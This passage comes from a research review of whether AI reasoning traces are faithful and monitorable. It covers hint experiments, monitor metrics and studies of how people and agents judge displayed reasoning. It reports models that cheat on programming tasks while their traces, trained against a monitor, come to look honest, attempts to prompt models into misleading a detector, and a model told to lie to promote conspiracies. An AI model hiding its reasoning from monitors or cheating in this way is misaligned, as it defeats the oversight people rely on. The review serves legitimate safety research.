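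Next they generated 128 responses per question and calculated how often a group of up to 16 would include at least one that acknowledged the hint. For Gemma, this rate reached almost 90% when the hint was the professor's opinion. They interpret the rise as a sign that single traces are incomplete, but any rate above zero would rise with more traces. If each trace independently mentioned the hint 13% of the time, 16 traces would include a mention 89% of the time, and a receiver with one trace would still usually see no mention. Even with more traces, the models hardly ever acknowledged two other hints, one in the question's metadata and one that marked answers with black squares.

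Their most informative experiment separated two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model writes for each. The average direct and indirect effects are then:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

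The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added but the old trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the trace it produced is kept. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and question set, even though the professor was never acknowledged in the traces. The hint had changed the reasoning, which had changed the answer. With the metadata hint, which stated the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, so those traces look more like rationalisation.

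These results weaken the claim that traces play no part in producing answers. They are less reassuring for someone who reads a trace to find out what swayed the model, because a trace can help produce an answer and still conceal what started the reasoning. The original experiments used only small models. The version that Zaman and Srivastava (2026) published in July adds reasoning models. They conclude that missing hint words don't prove a trace unfaithful, but they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

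### Clues that a model can't use without writing

If traces are most informative about work that needs a scratchpad, they should reveal the use of a complicated hint better than the use of a simple one. METR tested this in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It collected 199 hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are impractical to guess, and for each model kept only the problems it failed in all ten attempts. It then added a hint to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the hint.

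The 131 clues varied in difficulty. Some stated the answer outright. In others, an email or a piece of code contained a small puzzle, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. To measure difficulty, the researchers asked each model to solve each clue without writing any reasoning. They classed a clue as trivial if the model gave the right number at least 99% of the time, and as requiring written reasoning if it did so at most 1% of the time.

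They also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge using a clue. The relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step from the clue to the answer, even if the model misdescribed where the numbers came from. For example, if the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model that claims to have seen 8 times 2 in a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23, fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one.

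The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with hard clues, but almost never failed by the relaxed one. In 21,272 responses where the clue required written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned a clue, and suspected that even those might be labelling errors.

METR then tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue without knowing that there was one. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the original prompt. o3 caught 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. It also caught about 99% of the responses that had used trivial clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge. When a model produces the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it, its trace looks odd whether or not it acknowledges the clue.

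A flag from this detector has a likelihood ratio of about 26 in favour of clue use (99.3% divided by 3.8%), and a clean reading has one of less than 0.01. Either result is far stronger evidence than the absence of an acknowledgement, but a flag may still not be enough if clue use is rare. If one response in a thousand used a clue, a thousand responses would produce about 39 flags, 38 of them false.

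Specialists spent 119 hours trying to prompt the models into misleading the detector and did not succeed, although they did make traces less faithful on easy clues. METR doesn't claim that this shows what a model could do if it were trained to mislead the detector. The experiment also made detection easier in two ways. The researchers had to instruct the models firmly to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. The responses without clues also came from easier problems with different prompts, so the detector may have picked up differences that would be missing in practice.

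The result therefore applies best to behaviour that requires planning. METR expects a trace to reveal little about simple influences, such as bias in reading a CV or a wish to please the user. The remark "Probably a time-zone thing" is also a simple influence, because a subagent can adopt it without using a scratchpad.

### Measuring what a reader can detect

METR's detector measured monitorability, the degree to which a given reader can detect a specified behaviour from the trace. The most extensive set of tests for this property comes from Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who published *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. As Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe them, the tests are of three types:

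- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the model.
- **Process tests** use problems with few known routes to the right answer, and ask whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask whether the monitor can detect something that researchers have established from the output, such as cheating on a programming task.

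*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score as the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor correctly flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the behaviour that it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero. METR's detector would score about 0.96.

Guan and colleagues compared monitors that read the trace with monitors that saw only the agent's actions. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) reports that the monitors that read the trace did substantially better in nearly all settings. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, as were traces the researchers extended by asking the model follow-up questions. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though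 it uses more computation. Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability, but that finding is a year old and predates the harder-to-monitor traces of GPT-6 Astra.

The intervention tests have a problem, because nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model chooses (B) in 30 out of 100 attempts without a hint and in 60 out of 100 with one. At least half of the 60 hinted answers must be due to the hint, but any particular one might have occurred anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor the benefit of the doubt. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the rates of the hinted answer without and with the hint, and let $s$ be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags. The sensitivity they use is

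$$\min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

In the example, $R$ is 0.5, so a monitor that flags 30 of the 60 answers gets full marks. Fu and colleagues prove that this figure is an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor really catches, and derive a lower bound:

$$\max\left(0, \frac{s + R - 1}{R}\right)$$

If the hint caused exactly 30 of the 60 answers, the monitor that flags 30 may have caught all 30 of the hint-caused answers or none of them, so the lower bound is zero. If it flagged 48, it must have caught at least 18, because at most 30 of its flags could fall on answers that would have occurred anyway. Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

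Hint tests can be difficult to use in practice. A LessWrong post from August 2026, *evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…*, applied them to three sizes of distilled DeepSeek R1 models. The hint had a strong enough effect to make a question usable for only 16% to 24% of the questions in two of the sets, and 3% to 5% in a third. Different questions qualify for different models, which makes their scores hard to compare.

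The post also reports errors in a test for cheating, in which a programming task has a length limit that no honest solution is supposed to meet. For one task, the limit was 96 characters, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93, so a monitor that correctly cleared it would have been marked wrong. According to the post, only outcome-property tests are very informative about catching misbehaviour, since the other two types measure how well a model communicates its influences and steps. But outcome-property tests need misbehaviour to detect, and in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the one public dataset of this type yielded no examples because the model did not misbehave.

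Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, prompt a language model to rate a trace's legibility (whether a person could follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). This method doesn't require hints or misbehaviour. Several leading models of the time scored highly on hard problems. A trace can score highly and still omit something that influenced the answer. The argument about continents that Gemini gave for the salt flat was easy to follow and led to its answer, but did not reveal the model's leaning towards No.

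### A revealing trace and a reader that misses it

Faithfulness concerns the link between the computation and the trace, while monitorability concerns the link between the trace and the reader's verdict. Li and colleagues use two experiments to argue that evidence for one link does not establish the other.

In the first, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to naming a vulnerability, then suppressed it while the model worked. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random directions, a difference just short of statistical significance. Of the 27 analyses that had named a vulnerability, 13 no longer did so after the suppression, and this effect was statistically significant. The results are weak evidence of some connection between what the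 model wrote about vulnerabilities and how it reached its verdicts.

The jury that accepted the argument about null characters then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Even with the reference answers, it agreed with the human grade in only 42% of cases, whereas marking every analysis as correct would have agreed in 53%. Its typical mistake was to accept a bad argument. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the researchers required quoted evidence for every precondition of a flaw, the jury marked almost none of the analyses as correct.

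A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades, so the jury's problem was competence, and longer or more faithful traces would not have fixed it. The jurors were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better. They add that once monitors surpass people, researchers will need to evaluate them with something other than human grades, such as running the reported attack to see if it works.

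In the second experiment, by contrast, DeepSeek-14B received a prompt stating that an expert endorsed a wrong option, and a GPT-5.4 monitor had to detect whether this had changed the model's answer. The monitor was right in all 22 test cases. However, it also had the correct answers, and the swayed responses always gave the expert's option while the others gave the right one, so it could have scored 22 out of 22 without reading the traces. Its perfect score was therefore no evidence that the traces were faithful or even useful. Seven attempts to find where in the network the expert's opinion took effect all failed.

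Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, explain mathematically why a trace can contain relevant information that doesn't help. Their main tool is mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output, and $Y$ the property that the monitor wants to detect, such as whether code cheats on its tests. An ideal monitor that reads the trace as well as the prompt gains accuracy $\delta$, and

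$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

If the trace carries no information about the property beyond what is in the prompt, even an ideal monitor gains nothing from reading it. If it carries 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information) of such information, the monitor's accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points, and the actual gain may be much smaller.

A trace can also be informative about the output but useless for judging the property in question. Its total information about the output is the sum of what it reveals about the property and what it reveals about the rest of the output once the property is known.

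The subagent's trace might let a reader predict exactly which line of code the subagent will blame, without helping the reader judge whether that diagnosis is right. This could happen if the trace is equally detailed for right and wrong diagnoses.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal because of what Anwar and colleagues call the information gap and elicitation error. An information gap means the monitor wrongly predicts what the agent will do from its trace. Elicitation error means the monitor correctly identifies what the agent did but fails to detect the property it is checking for. Li and colleagues' jury received the analyses and answers and still accepted bad ones, which looks like elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, and suggest using stronger monitors or more computation for each judgement. A copy of the agent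 would have no information gap, but it could easily make the same mistakes about code.

### Training that changes what traces reveal

A by-product is informative partly because nobody has optimised it. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its trace, the model can learn to write something else while behaving the same way. Fu and colleagues note that earlier work by OpenAI found this when models cheated on programming tasks. Anwar and colleagues saw it again when they rewarded a model for scoring well on a task it could cheat on and for satisfying a monitor that read its traces. The traces came to look honest while the model went on cheating. In some of their experiments, traces became less revealing even though the training did not target them.

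Training can also make traces more informative. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for traces that carry information about the output. This limited the damage, even when the model was also trained against a monitor, though such a reward can in principle improve the wrong part of the total. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how hints and other changes to the prompt affected them. Scores generally improved, but the two bounds sometimes gave conflicting results. On one set of logic problems, Qwen3.5-4B gained 12.45 points on the measure that uses the upper bound and lost 6.22 on the one that uses the lower bound.

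Teaching models to mention their influences carries a further risk. If a model learned to mention every hint, whether or not it used it, a mention would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Tests of such training therefore need to check specificity as well as sensitivity, as Fu and colleagues did.

### Reading the subagent's trace

If the coordinator has old traces with known outcomes, it can use the early mention of a time-zone error without knowing whether the trace is faithful. Suppose it reviews the subagent's 100 past diagnoses, 60 of which were right, and notes whether the subagent named each final diagnosis before looking at any evidence.

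| Final diagnosis first named | Right | Wrong | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at any evidence | 12 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.5:1 |
| After looking at some evidence | 48 | 16 | 2 | 3:1 |

An early guess is a bad sign for this subagent. Even if the quoted log entry is real and keeps its full ratio of 4, the odds reach only 2:1, and the coordinator shouldn't apply the fix. With a late diagnosis, the same entry would take the odds to 12:1. It would be enough even if the subagent had searched for five kinds of entry and stopped at the first it found, which gave a ratio of 1.8 and would take the odds to 5.4:1. (These products assume that, among right diagnoses and among wrong ones, the timing of the guess has no bearing on whether the subagent finds an entry. A subagent that guesses early may search harder for support, which would make its entry worth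 less.)

The missing hedges in *SELFDOUBT* were informative in the same way, whatever role hedging played in the computation. The coordinator should keep such a signal out of the subagent's training and instructions. If someone tells the subagent never to name a diagnosis early, it may still guess early but stop writing the guess down.

The trace can also contain leads that the coordinator can check elsewhere. The report didn't include the order times, but suppose the subagent wrote in its trace that one misdated order arrived at noon and didn't follow up. The coordinator can look up that order. If it did arrive at noon, that is strong evidence against the diagnosis, whether or not the trace is faithful. If no noon orders appear in the trace, the coordinator still has to check the order times, because the subagent may never have done so.

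Reading a subagent's reasoning is the wrong way to check whether the remark about time zones influenced it, since the subagent could adopt the suggestion without writing anything about it. The coordinator can instead run the subagent again with the remark removed. If the subagent blames a time-zone error in 40 of 50 runs with the remark and in 25 of 50 without it, then $R$ is 0.375. At these rates, at least three in eight of the time-zone diagnoses it makes with the remark present depend on the remark. The user may still have been right about the fault, but the coordinator can't count the user's guess and the subagent's diagnosis as two independent opinions.

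## Whether shown reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

Suppose the coordinator can't open the log or reproduce the fault, so it shows a person the subagent's report and asks whether the diagnosis looks right. The person's verdict is new evidence, and its likelihood ratio is the rate at which readers of such reports accept right diagnoses divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Researchers have measured both rates for several kinds of displayed reasoning, and the ratios are low.

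### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Many researchers used to argue for AI explanations because people who saw them made better decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores. In one study, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

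Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and gave them to 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a sentence or two arguing for the AI's choice. On the beer reviews, the AI scored 84% and unaided people scored 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. In general, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

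The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written arguments for the wrong options to match the tone and length of those for the right ones. Readers who couldn't find a flaw in an argument therefore couldn't tell from the quality of the writing whether it was right, which is what concerns people who see displayed reasoning as rhetoric.

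*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations written by a language model. Eighty people in five groups each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people's verdicts matched ChatGPT's, including in the groups that never saw it.

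| What people saw | Matched ChatGPT when it was right | Matched it when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 1.7 |

Readers were right 74% of the time when they saw ChatGPT's explanation, up from 59% when they saw the claim alone, but they would have scored 78% by adopting ChatGPT's verdict every time. Readers who saw arguments both for and against the claim avoided many of ChatGPT's errors but also missed some of its right answers. These readers based about a quarter of their decisions on both sides reaching the same verdict, which happened because ChatGPT sometimes conceded the point it was supposed to dispute. A stronger model might not give readers that clue.

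### Contradictions, sources and expressions of doubt

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested explanations separately from links to sources. Each of the 308 participants received eight factual questions, with answers from a fictional AI system that was right half the time.

| Response | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
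|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Some of the ratios are below 1 because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible from the start. The differences between rows are more useful than the ratios themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

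Most people never opened a source. Those who had links but didn't click on one accepted 74.8% of right answers and 75.8% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1. When people opened a link, they accepted 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.3. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links chatbots provide.

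Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the twelve for right answers did. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it wasn't. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, as the argument view would predict, but people still accepted most of the answers whose explanations contained them.

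An explanation can also tell the reader how sure the sender is, but ordinary explanations do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 75% to 78% for the internal probabilities of the three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini), but only 59% to 60% for people who read the explanations. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

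In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People took these words seriously. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of confidence.

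Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. This was a reanalysis of existing data, so it simulates rather than tests a system that reports its confidence honestly. It still supports the testimony view, because a few honest words about the speaker's confidence helped these readers more than a paragraph of reasons did.

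### Raw traces, summaries and arguments for and against

In a May 2026 study, Palod and colleagues compared five formats, including the raw reasoning trace of a model trained to reason, which none of the studies above showed people. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. These readers knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

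Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Every correct judgement earned 25 cents. The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups:

- **Answer alone:** no reasoning.
- **Trace:** R1's raw reasoning trace.
- **Summary:** a version of the trace that GPT-4o mini had condensed to under 250 words.
- **One-sided explanation:** DeepSeek V3's case that the answer was correct.
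- **For and against:** V3's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

The table gives the reported acceptance rates and accuracy, with likelihood ratios calculated from the acceptance rates. The brackets contain approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio for an acceptance | Ratio for a rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
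| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 (0.9–1.4) | 0.86 | 53.8% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 (1.1–1.7) | 0.54 | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 (1.0–1.6) | 0.69 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 (1.0–1.6) | 0.62 | 58.3% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 (1.1–1.9) | 0.61 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures show that reasoning traces were informative, although the paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". People who saw a trace accepted far more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. They also tied for the highest accuracy, and their rejections were stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than those of any other group.

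The paper also claims that traces and explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by its own figures, false trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, and lower in all four other groups, including 41.9% for traces. Summaries also improved on the answer alone in both columns, although the paper states that only arguments for and against did. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4, but the estimated ratio went up for them too.

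But the study was too small to rank the formats. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and they are too narrow because they treat every judgement as independent, even though each person made eight and half of all judgements concerned the same four problems. Acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0% with traces, which is probably more than chance. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments for and against, which could easily be chance. The study would have needed about 730 judgements of wrong answers in each group, or more than 180 people per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

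The best estimate is therefore that traces helped these readers a little, which is a reason not to ignore traces completely. We can't tell from the study how they helped. Some people may have checked a step, as they should under the argument view. Others may have noticed signs of difficulty in the trace, which is closer to reading it as a by-product.

Seeing the reasoning helps only a little in practice. If a person who has read the subagent's trace accepts the diagnosis, a ratio of 1.39 raises the coordinator's odds from 1.5:1 to 2.1:1, well short of the 4:1 it needs. For the odds to reach 4:1, three such readers would all have to accept the diagnosis, and their errors would have to be independent.

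#### Who benefited

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants rated how well they knew the problem. The table shows the accuracy of their judgements by that rating.

| Format | Knew the answer at once | Might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
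| For and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no reasoning. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, and a long trace or a list of objections may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgement. This group was probably small, because the researchers had recruited people they expected to struggle. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with arguments for and against. Those who couldn't solve it, and so depended most on the AI, were most accurate and had the lowest false trust when they saw the trace. These differences are even less certain than the overall ones.

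#### What felt helpful

Participants who saw some reasoning also said whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of arguments for and against, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of raw traces. People rated the raw trace least helpful, although it was the only text that R1 had written while working on the problem. The one-sided explanations, which they rated most helpful, came from a different model that had seen only the question and the answer.

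Reading displayed reasoning as a by-product is risky, because readers don't reliably recognise which text is one. Kim and colleagues found a similar confusion in interviews before their experiment. Nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

Whether people found a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The reported figures imply that about 55% of answers were right when people found the trace helpful, compared with about 44% when they didn't. People were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to find a trace helpful when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

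### Errors that readers miss

An answer can be right even when its reasoning is bad, so Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people to judge the reasoning itself. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model write step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict. They left some of the reasoning free of errors and put one error into the rest: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. In half the items, the verdict matched the consensus of the people who originally labelled the scenario. Each of 800 participants saw one item and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

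| Reasoning | Said there was an error | When the verdict matched the consensus | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

These readers could find faults, but most didn't notice when a step was missing. They were 2.7 times as likely to see no error in clean reasoning as in reasoning with a contradiction, but only 1.4 times as likely as in reasoning with a missing step. Omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six models. Similarly, someone reading the subagent's report is more likely to notice that two log times conflict than that the order times are missing.

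The question itself told participants to look for errors, so people who read an explanation in passing would probably notice fewer.

Whether people reported an error also depended on the verdict. When the reasoning contained none of the three listed errors, people still found fault with 4% of it if the verdict matched the consensus and 27% if it didn't. The researchers treat both as false alarms, but reasoning that ends in a verdict most people reject may well contain some other error.

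The verdict affected agreement even more than the quality of the reasoning did. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 5.86 for a consensus verdict with clean reasoning, 4.62 for a consensus verdict with contradictory reasoning, and 2.54 for the opposite verdict with clean reasoning. People had their own moral opinions about the scenarios, so they needed the reasoning less than someone judging an unfamiliar program would.

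People who noticed an error in the reasoning rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7. Those who missed an error rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by inserting words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged items, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. This supports treating displayed reasoning as rhetoric, because a few adverbs changed how critically people read. But these rates seem to include items without errors, since the flawed items alone would average about 58%. Some of the drop in reported errors with confident wording may therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would not harm readers.

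People are at least as vulnerable when the sender has been told to mislead them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It moved average belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

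Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguing for it did, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it. Overall, the experiment still favours treating displayed reasoning as rhetoric.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed a simple account of when explanations help people make decisions: they help to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person who hears only "yes" must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a route can take a long search, but checking one takes only as long as the route. (A bad route doesn't show that the maze has no way out, so the check works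 better for accepting the answer than for rejecting it.)

Most explanations do little to help a person check an AI's answer. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that weighed most, the list may describe the AI's calculation accurately and still give a judge no way to check the prediction. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions, though they accept that it may matter to someone debugging the AI. Their position supports the argument view over the view that explanations are by-products, at least for a person deciding whether to accept one answer.

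Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. Experiments they had not sorted give a fairer test.

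Several of the results above fit their account. Sources were the only addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment that reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and the effect was largest among people who opened them. Self-contradictions are also easy to check, since the reader needs only the explanation, and they were the most common reason people in Si and colleagues' study gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation.

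The results for raw traces fit Fok and Weld's account less well. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their readers couldn't verify, yet the readers still seemed to do slightly better with traces. Partial checks may have helped, since a person who can't solve a problem may still notice an arithmetic slip. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree. Or the traces may contain other useful signs, such as expressions of doubt, which the account leaves out. The effect is too uncertain to decide between these explanations.

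An explanation can also save time by discouraging people from checking. In Si and colleagues' study, people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the Wikipedia passages, 1.0 minute with ChatGPT's explanation, and 2.7 minutes with both, so the explanation did not make the passages quicker to use. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with only the passages. That difference could be chance in groups of 16, but there was no sign that the explanation helped anyone check.

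## Whether AI models respond to the quality of each other's reasoning

If no person is available to read the subagent's report, the coordinator could show it to other AI agents. Similarly, in many systems several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, but "discussion" describes it better because the agents needn't take opposing sides and no judge decides between them.

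Discussion works as intended if agents can tell good reasoning from bad. Reading a peer's reasons would then turn wrong answers into right ones much more often than the reverse. Agents tend to agree by the end of a discussion, but they could also reach agreement by copying each other or siding with the majority.

### Answers that change without any peers

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers might have changed it anyway. To find out how often this happens, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 cases of one agent facing one question. In each case, the agent answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

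- **Alone:** the agent saw its own first answer and an instruction to reconsider.
- **With answers:** it also saw the first answers of its four peers.
- **With reasoning:** it also saw the reasoning behind those answers.

Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they saw their peers' reasoning. They made nearly three quarters as many changes alone as they did with their peers' reasoning, so someone who tested only the last condition might have wrongly attributed every change to the peers.

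The 37% applies only to questions on which GPT-4o was already inconsistent. Such rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the full GPQA-Diamond set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rates also vary by model. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

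### What the peers' reasoning added

Hao and colleagues then sorted GPT-4o's changes of answer by how much information each one required. The last two rows of the table include only switches to an answer that a peer had given.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.8% | 23.5% | 38.7% |
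| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 36.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% |
| Seeing peers' reasoning | 487 | 30.0% | 34.1% | 35.9% |

In the 487 cases in the last row, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw its peers' answers, but changed it when it read their reasons. These changes included 146 corrections and 166 new errors. If GPT-4o were good at judging reasons, corrections should far outnumber new errors.

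These counts are a little unfair to the agents, because a wrong agent can't adopt a right answer that no peer has given. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer. The researchers therefore compared agents that were right with wrong agents that had at least one peer with the right answer, and adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer.

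| What the agent saw | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers | 24.4% | 33.1% | 1.36 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 32.1% | 40.4% | 1.26 |

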